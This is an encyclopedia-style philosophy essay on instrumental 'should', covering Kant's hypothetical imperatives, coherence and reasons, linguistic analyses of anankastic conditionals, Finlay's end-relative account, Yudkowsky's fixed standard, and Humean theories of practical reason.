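# Judging an Agent's Ends, and What "Should" Means for a Goal-Directed System

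## Ends, means and the kinds of "should"

People use an instrumental "should" to recommend or assess an action as a means to some end. For example, someone can say that a chess player should move her queen, or that a burglar should have cut the alarm, without caring whether the player wins or the burglar gets away. Philosophers disagree about what this "should" means, whether it gives the player or the burglar any reason to act, and whether anyone can judge the ends themselves good or bad.

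Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), compares the instructions a physician needs to make a patient healthy with those a poisoner needs to kill a man with certainty. He writes that the two sets are "to this extent of equal worth", because each serves its aim perfectly. Both are what he called imperatives of skill, rules for bringing about an end whether or not it is rational or good, so he was not claiming that poisoning is as good as healing. In the same passage he complains that parents, who cannot know what ends a child will grow up to have, worry so much about teaching him skills for all sorts of ends that they commonly neglect to train his judgement about which ends are worth having.

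Suppose a chemist reads the poisoner's plan and tells him that he should use a larger dose. One question is what her sentence means. It may mean only that the smaller dose will not kill, or it may be closer to advice. Another is whether the poisoner now has a normative reason to use the larger dose, meaning a fact that counts in favour of using it, whether or not it moves him. A third is whether the killing can be a mistake at all, and if so, whether the standard is morality, the poisoner's other wants, or reason itself.

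Knowing what a "should" sentence means does not settle whether anyone has a reason to act on it. A toxicologist can agree that the chemist's sentence is true and deny that the poisoner has any reason to increase the dose. Someone else may say that wanting the victim dead gives him a reason, and still call the end monstrous. Other philosophers think that a reason to take the means presupposes an end worth pursuing. Joseph Raz writes in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* that much of the recent interest in the subject came from arguments for this view.

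### Ends and means

An end is whatever an agent intends or wants to bring about; "aim" and "goal" mean the same here. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that people choose wealth, flutes and instruments in general for the sake of something else, and concludes that "not all ends are final ends". A person holds a final end for its own sake and an instrumental end because of what it will lead to. If the poisoner wants his uncle dead for the inheritance, the death is an instrumental end, and the money probably is too. If he simply hates his uncle, the death may be a final end.

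The heir's end is much easier to criticize than the hater's. If the uncle has left the heir nothing, the heir's end is a mistake by his own standards, and we can say so without a theory of value. We can't criticize the hater's end in this way. The hard disputes about whether ends are open to criticism are mostly about ends like his.

The hater values his uncle's death for its own sake. Calling it his final end describes that attitude, and the death may still have no value at all. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Christine Korsgaard (2012) separates two distinctions that she thinks philosophers often confuse. The distinction between ends and means, or final and instrumental goods, concerns what people value things for. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness concerns whether a thing has its value in itself. Langton (2007), who begins her discussion of intrinsic value with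 these two distinctions, reports Korsgaard's verdict that moral philosophy has got into a mess by neglecting them.

Philosophers use "means" broadly, for nearly anything that helps bring about an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives several examples. Flicking a switch causes a room to light up, while playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata. Registering for a conference meets a precondition for attending it, and vaccination prevents an illness that could stop a pupil from finishing the school year. Something can also count as a means if it only gives the end a chance of coming about.

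Because so many things count as a means, an instrumental "should" can mean that an action is the only way to the end, one way among several, or the best way. Jonathan Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, considers a traveller going from London to Paris. Flying may be the best way to get there, but if a slower route would let her visit friends, it may be rational to take that instead. "You should fly" could then be correct about getting to Paris but poor advice for her. Much of the philosophical discussion focuses on necessary means, for which the agent has no alternative.

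### Wanting and intending

The word "end" covers both what a person wants and what she intends, and the difference matters when she does nothing about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to own a BMW but does not intend to work at the kind of job that would pay for one. Her attitudes are coherent, even if she goes on wanting the car for the rest of her life. But if she intends to buy the car this year, believes that she can do so only if she takes a better-paid job, and does not intend to take it, her attitudes are no longer coherent.

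Way makes the same point with two conflicting ends. A person who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see the last showing of a film will fail to take the means to one of those ends. This need not make her irrational, but she would be irrational if she intended both.

The requirement here is the instrumental rule, which philosophers often call the instrumental principle: do not intend an end while failing to intend the means that you believe necessary to it. The rule mentions belief because whether a person is coherent depends on what she believes, even if she is mistaken. A woman who does not know that her visa has expired is not incoherent in making no plan to renew it, although she must renew it to travel. If she believes that it has expired and that she cannot travel without a valid one, intends to travel, and does not intend to renew it, she is incoherent, even if the visa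 is in fact valid.

The focus on intention is fairly recent. The traditional answer, as Way calls it, is that a person's ends are the objects of her desires, and that being instrumentally rational means satisfying her desires or preferences as far as possible. Philosophers often read expected utility theory, which weights the strength of an agent's preference for each outcome by its probability, as a way of developing this view. The woman who wants the BMW is blameless on this view too, provided that she wants her present working life more. The two approaches are compatible, but a claim about what someone's "ends" require can be plausible for intentions and false for wants, so it helps to check which of the two an argument is about.

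### Hypothetical and categorical imperatives

Kant defines an imperative as the formula of a command of reason, and he says that all imperatives are expressed by an "ought". They apply only to agents who might fail to do what reason recommends. A perfectly good will would do it without being commanded, so Kant thought "ought" did not apply to such a will.

A hypothetical imperative presents an action as necessary for something else that the agent wills or might will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "If you intend to go to law school, take the LSAT" (an American law-school entrance test). Someone with no end that the test would serve can ignore this instruction; as Kant puts it, "we can always be rid of the precept if we give up the aim". A categorical imperative applies to the agent whatever her ends are, even if she changes them. Kant's example is the prohibition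 on making a promise one does not mean to keep.

The wording of an imperative does not show whether it is hypothetical or categorical. "You ought not to make a lying promise" contains no "if", but Kant points out that the speaker may mean only that the liar will lose people's trust if the lie comes out. The imperative is then hypothetical, and a liar who did not care about being trusted could disregard it. It is categorical only if the speaker means that such a promise is evil in itself.

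An imperative does not become categorical just because everyone shares the end it serves. Kant held that all human beings aim at happiness by natural necessity, so advice about how to be happy applies to everyone. He still classed this advice as hypothetical, because it recommends an action only as a means to happiness. He also doubted that it amounts to a command, because nobody can say with certainty what would make them happy.

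Philippa Foot argued that a rule of etiquette or a club rule applies to people whether or not following it serves any of their ends, yet a person may have no reason to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore separates two features of categorical imperatives: the command applies to the agent regardless of her ends, and she has a reason to comply regardless of her ends. Etiquette appears to have only the first feature. Anyone who claims that morality is categorical in the full sense has to show that it has the second as well.

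A hypothetical imperative involves both a fact about means and a claim about willing. For example, we learn from mathematics that to bisect a line by a reliable method, one must draw two arcs from its endpoints. It is a further claim that a person who fully wills the bisected line, and knows there is no other way to get it, also wills the drawing of the arcs. Kant thought this further claim follows from what it is to will an end, so long as reason has decisive influence on the agent. The chemist's remark to the poisoner likewise involves a fact about doses and a claim about what a man who wills that death must also will. Kant thought the claim about willing hardly needed discussion. Many later philosophers have disagreed, because an "ought" that depends on the agent's ends is still an "ought", and somebody has to explain why it binds the agent.

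### Having a reason and being coherent

"What would it be rational for her to do?" can mean either what would make her attitudes and actions fit with one another or what she has reason to do. People usually want to know the latter when they deliberate or seek advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the example of a madman who wants above all, and for its own sake, to start a nuclear war, and intends to do so. He knows that intending to press a particular button is both necessary and sufficient for starting the war.

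If he forms the intention to press the button, he is fully coherent, because the intention fits his plan and the plan fits his strongest desire. But his coherence doesn't settle whether he ought to form that intention. He ought to on a desire-based theory, which makes all normative reasons depend on what the agent wants, but presumably not on a value-based theory, which makes reasons depend on what is worth pursuing.

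If the madman keeps his plan but refuses to press the button, everyone has reason to be relieved, yet his attitudes still conflict. A physician's attitudes would conflict in the same way if he intended to cure a patient but did not intend the treatment he believed necessary. The same is true of a poisoner who does not intend to use the necessary poison. Coherence, like skill, does not depend on whether the end is good. The madman could become coherent again either by intending to press the button or by giving up the war. Whether the instrumental rule requires him to intend the means, or only forbids intending the end without the means, is a dispute about the rule's scope that belongs with the coherence view.

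Even for a sane agent, the coherent act may not be the one it has most reason to perform. According to Parfit (2001), reasons depend on the facts, while the rationality of an act depends on the agent's beliefs. A man who falsely believes that his hotel is on fire may be rational to jump into the canal, though he has no reason to jump. If he doesn't know that a dangerous treatment would save his life, taking it would be irrational, even though it is what he has most reason to do.

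These cases involve ignorance or error, so full information would resolve them. It would not help with the madman, who already knows what the button does. He also differs from the habitual smoker, who intends to light up because he intends to smoke. The smoker's intentions are consistent with each other but conflict with his strongest desire, which is for health. Since the madman has neither false beliefs nor inner conflict, the remaining disagreement is about whether wanting the war gives him a reason to start it.

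Some philosophers doubt that reason and coherence are independent. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe two such groups. One regards coherence as a side effect of responding correctly to reasons. The other derives a person's reasons from what she would want or intend if she were fully coherent.

### Five positions

The end-relative view holds that "should" always relates an action to some end, for instance as necessary for achieving it, and that the word itself does not evaluate the end. The Humean view holds that all of an agent's normative reasons depend on what she wants. It is named after David Hume, who wrote that preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. The coherence view holds that an agent who does not intend the means she believes necessary to her end has attitudes that do not fit together, whether or not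 the end is good. The Kantian view holds that willing an end already involves committing oneself to the means, and that the will is also subject to requirements of reason that do not depend on any end the agent happens to have. The objectivist view holds that some ends are worth pursuing and others are bad, whatever anyone wants.

These positions do not all compete. The end-relative view is mainly about what "should" means, while the Humean and objectivist views are about where reasons come from. Wallace and Kiesewetter report that most Humeans accept coherence requirements, and so do Kantians. One person could therefore say that the madman should press the button given what he is after, that he would be incoherent if he kept his plan but refused to press it, and that he has no reason to press it. A Humean would have to dispute only the last claim.

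## The view that "should" is always relative to an end

Someone who says that the madman should press the button can add "given what he is after" to make clear that she is not encouraging him. On the end-relative view, every "should" is relative to some end in this way, even when the speaker leaves the end unstated, and even when she is talking about morality. This is a claim about what a word means, so much of the evidence comes from linguistics. Linguists class "should" and "ought" as modals, together with "must", "have to", "may" and "can". They mostly discuss "ought" and treat "should" as equivalent to it.

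### Possibilities and rankings

The standard account of modals comes from the linguist Angelika Kratzer. As Condoravdi and Lauer (2016) explain it in *Anankastic conditionals are just conditionals*, the context of a conversation supplies a modal base and an ordering source. The modal base is a set of background facts that the speakers hold fixed, and it determines which possibilities are relevant. The ordering source is a set of propositions that describe some ideal, such as what the law requires or what a certain person wants. It ranks the possibilities, with u at least as good as v if every proposition in the ordering source that is true in v is also true in u. The best possibilities are those that no other relevant possibility beats, and "ought p" is true when p holds in all of them.

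Suppose a burglar is standing outside a house with a working alarm, and only three things can happen. We can rank these outcomes by his goals of getting the jewels and staying free, or by the law's demands that nobody break into houses and that nobody tamper with alarms.

| What happens | Which of his goals come true | Which legal demands he meets |
|---|---|---|
| He cuts the alarm and escapes with the jewels | both | neither |
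| He leaves the alarm alone, breaks in, and the police catch him empty-handed | neither | no tampering |
| He goes home | he stays free | both |

If we rank by his goals, the top row is best, so he ought to cut the alarm. If we rank by the law, the bottom row is best, so he ought to go home. The facts about the burglar and the house are the same in both cases. A policeman who says "He ought to have gone home" and a locksmith who says "He ought to have cut the alarm" can therefore both be right.

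Changing the background facts can change the verdict too. If we hold it fixed that the burglar is going to break in, the bottom row drops out and the middle row is the best one left by the law's standard, so he ought to leave the alarm alone. Ordinary legal talk depends on this. In *Anankastic Conditionals and Related Matters*, von Fintel and Iatridou (2006) give the example of John, who has obstructed his neighbour's driveway in a town that fines first offenders $25. In a perfectly lawful world nobody obstructs driveways or pays the fine, so "John has to pay a $25 fine" would be false if we considered only such worlds. Once we hold the obstruction fixed, he pays in the best remaining worlds, and the sentence is true.

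Kratzer's account is weaker than the end-relative view. It implies that an "ought" needs a ranking, but the ranking may come from a legal code or a moral ideal, neither of which has to be anybody's end. An objectivist could accept the account and add that one of the rankings is the correct one.

### "If you want to go to Harlem"

Linguists have found conditionals that begin "if you want" surprisingly hard to analyze, although they name the end and so should be the easiest case for the end-relative view. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare noticed that these conditionals have two readings. Von Fintel and Iatridou quote his examples: "If you want sugar in your soup, you should ask the waiter" and "If you want sugar in your soup, you should see a doctor". Asking the waiter is a way to get the sugar, but a speaker who recommends seeing a doctor is treating the wish for sugar as a symptom. Linguists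 call conditionals like the first anankastic, from the Greek word for necessity.

Kratzer's account easily handles the doctor example. On her analysis, an if-clause adds its content to the background facts without changing how possibilities are ranked. For "If you have any US income this year, you must declare it", we consider only possibilities in which you have such income, and rank them by the actual law. For the doctor example, we consider only possibilities in which you want sugar in your soup, and rank them by how well they serve your health.

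The same procedure goes wrong with the waiter, and with the example that most of the literature uses, "If you want to go to Harlem, you should take the A train". We consider possibilities in which you want to go to Harlem, but we still rank them by the goals you actually have. If going to Harlem is not one of those goals, the ranking doesn't favour getting there, and the sentence can be false even when the A train is the only way. The linguist Kjell Johan Sæbø first pointed this out in 1985. He proposed that the if-clause can also add the thing wanted (that you go to Harlem), rather than the wanting, to the ranking.

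Sæbø's repair gives the wrong result when the listener has a conflicting goal. In Condoravdi and Lauer's version of the example, a stranger looks lost on a subway platform. You guess that he is going to Harlem and tell him that if he wants to go there, he has to take the A train. In fact he is going to Hoboken, which only the PATH train reaches. What you told him is still true, but on Sæbø's analysis it is false. The ranking now contains both Harlem and Hoboken, and he cannot go to both, so he takes the A train in only some of the best possibilities. The analysis also makes it true that if he wants to go to Harlem, he can take the PATH train. As Cariani says in *Default Premise Semantics*, an adequate account has to give the hypothetical goal priority whenever it conflicts with an actual one.

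Von Fintel and Iatridou achieve this by separating the hypothetical goal from the listener's other goals. On their account, "you have to take the A train" is short for "to go to Harlem, you have to take the A train", and only the goal of going to Harlem determines what the listener has to do. The listener's other goals can still affect what he ought to do. Suppose that the A train and the C train both go to Harlem, and that the footballer Ruud van Nistelrooy, whom you would love to meet, is on the C train. To go to Harlem, you don't have to take the C train, but von Fintel and Iatridou think you ought to.

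Condoravdi and Lauer think the conditional needs no such special treatment, and look instead for an ordinary meaning of "want" that would prevent the conflict. An idle wish for a BMW would not prevent it, but people also use "want" for preferences that guide what they do, which Condoravdi and Lauer call effective preferences. Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Anankastic conditionals are still a mystery*, compares these preferences with plans. Nobody can plan to go to both Seattle and Melbourne tonight while believing that impossible.

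On this account the Harlem sentence contains two modals, the spoken "have to" and a silent "necessarily". The silent one covers every possibility that fits the speaker's true beliefs and in which the listener has an effective preference for going to Harlem. "Have to" holds in such a possibility if, of the things he could do, all those ranked best by his effective preferences there involve taking the A train. If he knows that he cannot get to both places, he has no effective preference for going to Hoboken in any possibility where he has one for going to Harlem. His actual destination therefore doesn't affect the ranking, and the sentence is true.

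Phillips-Brown objects that effective preferences exclude only conflicts that the agent knows about. A traveller may be set on going to both Harlem and Hoboken because he wrongly thinks he has time for both. His ranking then contains two goals that he cannot both achieve, and the Harlem sentence is false again. The problem arises even if the speaker only leaves open that her listener is in this position, as speakers nearly always do, because hardly anyone foresees every clash among his plans. Condoravdi and Lauer restrict the silent "necessarily" to the most typical possibilities, but Phillips-Brown thinks the details of the case can be filled in so that the restriction makes no difference. *A pragmatic solution to anankastic conditionals* (2025) raises the separate worry that the same puzzle arises for conditionals about attitudes other than wanting. If so, a special meaning of "want" would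 solve only part of it.

The linguists in this dispute agree that the desires of the stranger on the platform don't affect whether the Harlem sentence is true, because the words "if you want" introduce an end that he may or may not have. The speaker could have said "To go to Harlem, you have to take the A train" without mentioning wanting. This supports the end-relative view of instrumental uses and counts against the idea that such sentences are about what the listener's desires require.

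It also helps explain why one kind of inference fails. Dunaway and Silk observe in *Whither Anankastics?* that we often accept one of these conditionals, accept that the person has the want, and still resist the conclusion. Silk's example in *Why 'Ought' Detaches* is that if you want to torture innocent people as they did in medieval times, you ought to use thumbscrews. Learning that somebody wants this would not lead us to conclude that he ought to torture innocent people with thumbscrews. Silk argues that the conclusion follows only if we rank possibilities the same way throughout. In the conditional, we rank them by the torturer's goal, but when we hear the conclusion by itself, we rank them by something else, most likely morality.

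### Finlay's analysis

Stephen Finlay, in *‘Ought’: Out of Order*, argues that sentences about what someone ought to do need no ranking of possibilities. In his view, the end can be added to the background facts instead. To assess "To go to Harlem, you must take the A train", we suppose that you will get to Harlem and check whether you take the A train in every possibility that remains. If you do, the sentence is true. Possibilities in which you go to Hoboken instead don't affect the result, because the supposition rules them out.

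"Must" then means "in all the possibilities" and "may" means "in some". Finlay proposes that "ought", which is weaker than "must" and stronger than "may", means roughly "in most", or more exactly "in more than any alternative". This suits sentences that have nothing to do with advice. "It ought to rain today" means that, on the evidence, rain is likelier than no rain. He thinks the "ought" of advice is the same word with an end added to the background:

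*To achieve e, S ought to do p* means that, given the background facts and that e comes about, S is more likely to do p than any of the alternatives.

The definition contains no evaluative word, so a toxicologist can say what a murderer ought to use to escape detection without approving of the murder. Her remark is what Raz calls a detached statement.

The definition may look backwards, because it uses the probability of the action given the end rather than the probability of the end given the action. The two probabilities can rank actions differently. Suppose a traveller wants to catch a flight and can drive to the airport by route A or route B. She usually takes A, which gets her there in time on half of her trips. She rarely takes B, which gets her there in time on nine trips out of ten. She ought to take B, even though, given that she caught the flight, she more probably took A.

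Suppose she takes route A with probability 0.9 and route B with probability 0.1. In 100 trips she takes A 90 times and succeeds 45 times, and she takes B 10 times and succeeds 9 times. She catches her flight on 54 trips, 45 of them by route A, so the probability that she took A, given that she succeeded, is 45/54, or about 0.83. The definition therefore implies that she ought to take A, the worse route, because she is in the habit of taking it.

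Finlay avoids this result by excluding from the background facts everything about which option the agent is disposed to choose. Each option then starts with the same probability, which he calls "symmetry of choice". If the traveller takes each route 50 times, she succeeds 25 times by A and 45 times by B. The probability that she took B, given that she succeeded, is 45/70, or about 0.64, so the definition gives the right answer.

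The restriction works in general, as Bayes' theorem shows:

P(action | end) = P(end | action) × P(action) / P(end)

P(end) is the same for every action we are considering, and so is P(action), given symmetry of choice. The action that is most likely given the end is therefore always the action that makes the end most likely.

Finlay has a reason for the restriction besides the fact that it gives the right answers. Suppose Max is running from the police and won't mingle with the crowd because he wrongly believes that doing so wouldn't help him escape. It is still true that, to evade arrest, Max could mingle with the crowd. When we judge what someone could do, we ignore what he is inclined to do, and Finlay thinks we do the same when we judge what he ought to do. He connects this with Kant's claim that someone deliberating must regard herself as free to choose any of her options.

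Fabrizio Cariani objects that a conversation may supply ordinary, evidence-based probabilities, and that options that start out equally likely may not stay so once the speakers add a fact, such as that it is snowing. Finlay replies that thought about what someone ought to do by its nature disregards evidence about what she will do, and that we make the options equally likely again after adding any such fact. The reply seems right about what we disregard, but it does not quite establish equal probabilities, because disregarding the traveller's habits leaves us with no probability for either route. Finlay assigns each route a probability of one half by relying on the classical theory of probability, which treats a probability as a share of the possibilities. He defends that theory as the one built into common sense, but admits that it faces difficulties.

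One could avoid the whole problem by defining what someone ought to do as whatever makes the end most likely. Finlay's less direct definition gives the same verdicts, but it also lets "ought" have the same meaning in advice as in "It ought to rain today." How much that matters depends on how strange it would be for English to use one word for two unrelated things.

Finlay's account does better than Kratzer's in some cases. He imagines Theseus rushing through the Labyrinth to kill the minotaur before it slaughters his compatriots, and coming to three doors. Door A gives him a 0.5 chance of success, door B a 0.3 chance, and door C none. If he is equally likely to choose each door, then given that he succeeds, the probability that he chose A is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, and the probability that he chose B is about 0.38. So he ought to choose A, although he doesn't have to, because he could choose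 B. He must choose one of the two, and he must not choose C. On Kratzer's account, if we rank possibilities only by whether he saves his compatriots, the best ones include some in which he goes through B, so it is not true that he ought to choose A. We could add reliability to the ranking as a secondary goal, as von Fintel and Iatridou have suggested. Finlay answers that Theseus ought to choose A even if saving his compatriots is all that matters.

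Finlay is less convincing on odd sentences. He objects that von Fintel and Iatridou's account can make it true that to go to Harlem, you ought to kiss Ruud van Nistelrooy, if you also want to kiss him and he will be on the train. They say such sentences are bad advice but not false, which he finds implausible. But his own definition of "must" appears to make it true that for you to get to Harlem, two and two must make four, because that holds in every possibility. He has to use the same defence and say that this sentence is odd but not false.

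### More than one end

Advice usually has to take account of several ends. In a much-discussed philosophical puzzle, ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, nobody knows which, and floodwater is coming. If we block the shaft they are in, all ten live. If we block the other one, all ten drown. If we block neither, nine live for certain. Most people judge that we ought to block neither shaft. But that is the one option that cannot save all ten, so the end behind this judgment cannot be to save them all.

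Finlay suggests that when nobody names an end, the "ought" is relative to the outcome that the relevant people would most prefer to pursue, given how likely each outcome is. In the miners case, this is saving at least nine miners. He points out that if someone asks why we ought to block neither shaft, "In order to save at least nine" is a natural answer, while "In order to save all of them" is odd.

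He acknowledges that one case fits his definition less well. Suppose six miners are in shaft A and four are in shaft B. It seems we ought to block A but don't have to, since we could block B. But blocking A is the only way to save six miners, so by his definition we must block A if that is our end. He suggests that speakers use "ought" here to hint that they find the other end, saving the four, acceptable. He may be right, but then the difference between "ought" and "must" comes from what speakers hint, whereas in Theseus's case it came from the probabilities.

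In both cases, people first decide how to weigh the certainty of saving nine lives against an even chance of saving ten, and then use "ought" to say how to get the outcome they have settled on. Finlay regards this as a merit, because knowing English should not commit anyone to a rule about risk. But a person who asks what she ought to do often wants help with the weighing. *Weight for Stephen Finlay* (Evers 2011) raises a related objection, that on Finlay's analysis what someone ought to do can fail to match the balance of her reasons.

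### The moral "ought"

An "ought" sentence can be relative to an end it doesn't mention. If someone asks what Max ought to do to evade arrest, the answer "He ought to mingle with the crowd" leaves the end unstated because the question has already supplied it. Someone who says "Citizens ought not to condone torture by their government" also mentions no end, and does not seem to have left one out, but by itself this is little evidence that the claim is relative to no end.

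The harder problem is that moral speakers keep telling a listener what he ought to do even when he does not have the relevant end. We stop telling Max that he ought to mingle with the crowd once we learn that he does not intend to evade arrest. But we keep telling Grover that he ought to brush his teeth after we learn that he does not care about his health, and we certainly don't withdraw a remark about torture because the listener is indifferent to suffering. Finlay's analysis allows these sentences to be true, since it does not require the agent to have the end, but it is puzzling why anyone would keep telling someone how to get something he does not want.

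Finlay replies that the moral force of such remarks is rhetorical. Speakers normally leave an end unmentioned when everyone present shares it. When a speaker leaves it unmentioned to a listener who plainly does not share it, she talks as though he did, often to make a demand. A father who says "In this family, we do not belch at the dinner table!" has usually just heard someone belch. In the same way, the moral speaker demands that the listener care about the end and act accordingly. The demand comes from how she uses the sentence, and "ought" keeps its usual meaning. The sentence may be true of a listener who has no reason to comply, just as Foot thought the rules of etiquette can apply to people who have no reason to follow them.

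When someone says that people ought not to make the innocent suffer, they may be stating an ultimate end, with no further end for "ought" to be relative to. Finlay suggests, though he admits this is speculative, that the end is then the very thing recommended. The sentence would mean that, in order that the innocent not suffer, people ought not to make them suffer. That is trivially true, but trivial truths can be useful, as when someone says "a fact is a fact" to stop wishful thinking.

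The man who hates his uncle can use the same device. "My uncle ought to die" is trivially true relative to the uncle's death, just as "Your uncle ought to live" is trivially true relative to the uncle's survival. If he says the first and his sister says the second, neither has said anything false, and their quarrel consists entirely of conflicting demands. Finlay accepts this, but reports that most metaethicists think people with different moral codes contradict each other, and would count it against a theory if it implied otherwise.

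The appeal to demands works best when there is a listener. Someone who privately wonders whether she ought to report her brother to the police is not making a demand on anybody. If she is wondering which choice would cause less suffering, Finlay can say that her question is relative to that end. But she may be wondering whether to care more about her brother or about the law. Finlay considers a pure case of this kind, based on the mythical king Cepheus, who has to choose between saving his kingdom and saving his daughter Andromeda. If these are the king's only two ends, then "Which ought I to save?" has no answer, and in Finlay's view it is not an intelligible question about what he ought to do. Cepheus can still decide what to do. Finlay notes that everybody needs some capacity of this kind, because people sometimes have to choose when the considerations on each side are equal.

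That is consistent, but Cepheus would probably feel that he could choose wrongly, and defenders of the theory have to explain this feeling away. Readers who share the feeling will think that the end-relative view describes many uses of "ought" well but leaves out the one that matters most to Cepheus.

### Yudkowsky's fixed standard

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, agrees that "should" depends on an unstated standard, but he denies that the standard changes with the end under discussion. In his account, a speaker's "should" refers to one large function that evaluates states of affairs by such things as life, consciousness, fairness and beauty. Nobody can write this function out in full, which he thinks is why every short definition of "should" seems to leave something out, and why people come to believe that the word names a mysterious extra property.

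The function is recorded only in human brains, but according to Yudkowsky it is not about brains. Suppose someone offers Gary a pill that would change his preferences. Gary refuses because taking it would not change what is right. Yudkowsky concludes that when Gary asks what is right, he is not asking what would match his preferences. The example does not establish this, because a man who cared only about satisfying his present preferences would also refuse a pill that would make him work against them.

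Yudkowsky also discusses other minds without relying on the pill. He holds that a paperclip maximizer's liking for paperclips makes no moral difference, where a paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical machine whose only goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. He compares rightness with being a prime number. A heap of five pebbles is prime whether or not anyone cares about primes. Likewise, murder would be no less wrong if someone built a mind that cared about prime heaps and not at all about murder.

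Finlay and Yudkowsky could agree that if the machine is to make more paperclips, it should buy more wire. They would disagree about "The machine should stop making paperclips". On Finlay's view, this sentence is incomplete until the context supplies an end, and it may be true relative to human survival but false relative to making more paperclips. Yudkowsky would consider it complete because the standard is part of what the speaker means by "should", and the machine's goal does not affect whether the sentence is true.

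A fixed standard makes moral disagreement easier to understand. If the nephew and his sister use "ought" for the same function, they contradict each other, and at least one of them is mistaken. But Yudkowsky also writes of the function that "any particular human" refers to, which leaves open whether two people's functions are the same. If the nephew's differs from his sister's, they are talking past each other, much as they are on Finlay's account. The machine is an extreme case. If it used a word like "should" for whatever increases the number of paperclips, its sentences would not contradict ours. We could truly say that it should stop, but Yudkowsky accepts that this truth need not motivate a mind built to care about something else.

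## The Humean view: reasons come from what the agent wants

Yudkowsky can correctly say that the paperclip maximizer should stop, but this does not show that the machine has any reason to. On the Humean view, it has a reason to stop only if stopping would serve something it wants, and the same is true of the nephew who hates his uncle. Hume himself probably did not hold this view.

### Hume on passion and reason

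In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume attacks the common idea that reason and passion compete for control of a person and that reason ought to win. He uses "passion" to mean any desire or emotion, and "reason" to mean the ability to discover what is true and false.

Hume begins with what moves people to act. Reasoning can tell us that one thing causes another, but this matters to us only if we care about the cause or the effect. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what will pay his debt. If he did not care about the debt, or about anything else the total could help him with, the total would not move him. Hume infers that reason alone never produces an action. He adds that it can't prevent one either, because it would have to oppose the passion behind the action, and anything that can oppose a passion could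 also produce an action by itself. This is why he writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

His other argument is that a passion cannot be contrary to reason because it cannot be true or false. Something is contrary to reason, he thinks, when it disagrees with what it represents, as a false belief does. But a passion does not represent anything. When he is angry, he says, his anger no more refers to another object "than when I am thirsty, or sick, or more than five foot high".

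Hume allows that people loosely call a passion unreasonable when it depends on a false belief or leads someone to choose means that will not work. A man might, for example, long for a fruit because he wrongly expects it to taste excellent. Even then, Hume says, the judgment is unreasonable, not the passion. If the nephew knows all about his uncle and the poison, he is not being unreasonable on Hume's view.

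The claim that passions represent nothing is hard to believe, since people are usually angry at someone about something, and the nephew wishes for a particular event. But Hume's argument doesn't need that claim. A belief that fails to match the world is false, while a desire that fails to match it is only unsatisfied, and the person may try to change the world. The nephew's wish is not false just because his uncle is alive. This defends the claim that desires cannot be false, but Hume also needs the claim that only falsehood is contrary to reason. Anyone who thinks that some ends are not worth pursuing will reject that.

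The argument also seems to imply more than most Humeans want. Intentions and actions do not represent anything either, so they cannot be contrary to reason, even when a person ignores the means to his own end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers, including Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Christine Korsgaard, therefore read Hume as a sceptic about practical reason altogether. It cites John Broome's example of a man who knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the window. He intends to live, but sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. He has no false beliefs, so on Hume's account he does nothing unreasonable.

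Kieran Setiya has objected to the sceptical reading. One way to resist it is to point out that Hume denies that reason can condemn a passion, but does not deny that we can criticize people on other grounds. In the same section he calls strength of mind a virtue, and explains it as the prevalence of calm passions, such as kindness to children, over violent ones. So he could fault a man who ruins himself in a rage for weakness, though not for being unreasonable.

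On either reading, Hume does not hold the modern Humean view. If someone chooses total ruin against her strongest desires, a modern Humean thinks she has most reason not to, whereas Hume says her choice need not be contrary to reason.

### Gin, petrol and present motives

The modern view has two main forms. On the objective desire-based theory, a person has reason to do whatever would in fact best satisfy her strongest present desires for things she wants for their own sake. On the subjective theory, she has reason to do whatever would best satisfy those desires if her beliefs about her circumstances were true.

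Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, gives a case in which the subjective and objective theories give different answers. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin, but it contains petrol. On the subjective theory he has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, and on the objective theory he doesn't. Williams prefers the objective answer because it is natural to say that the man only thinks he has a reason. But he grants that if the man drinks it, we can explain his action in the same way as if the bottle had held gin, and that the man acts rationally relative to his false belief.

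The subjective theory has to take account of probabilities as well as beliefs. Sinhababu (2011), in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, gives the example of paying $1 for a 1 percent chance of $500. The buyer doesn't believe she will win, but the chance is worth $5 on average, so buying it is rational. Sinhababu therefore says the rational action is the one that maximizes expected desire satisfaction, a version of expected utility.

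He raises this in reply to an objection from Korsgaard. Many Humeans also think that people always do what their desires, together with their beliefs, most strongly move them to do. If doing that is also always rational, nobody can act irrationally. Korsgaard's example is Howard, a man in his thirties who needs a course of injections to live past fifty. He agrees that a long life is the greater good, but refuses the injections because they horrify him.

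Sinhababu answers by distinguishing a desire's standing strength from how strongly it moves someone at the moment. Howard has a standing desire for a long life, which he keeps even when he is asleep, and it is stronger than his standing aversion to needles. But he imagines the needle much more vividly than he imagines being sixty, so the aversion moves him more strongly when he decides. What he does depends on how strongly each desire moves him at the moment, while what it is rational for him to do depends on the standing desires. Howard therefore counts as irrational, as he should. But if his standing aversion to needles were stronger, Sinhababu would have to call his refusal rational, even though Howard himself judges a long life to be better.

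Williams ties reasons less closely to strength of desire. On his view, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing motives could lead her to it. These motives include loyalties, projects and habits of emotional reaction as well as desires in the ordinary sense, and they need not be selfish.

Deliberation is also more than finding causes of what one wants. Someone who wants an entertaining evening may have to work out what would make the evening entertaining. Someone with two projects may find that she can complete both if she does them in the right order. A person can even lose a desire by imagining vividly what satisfying it would be like. The nephew might be appalled once he pictured his uncle's death, and then his hatred would give him no reason to kill. (Some Humeans build in more correction than this, and count only the desires a person would have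 if fully informed.)

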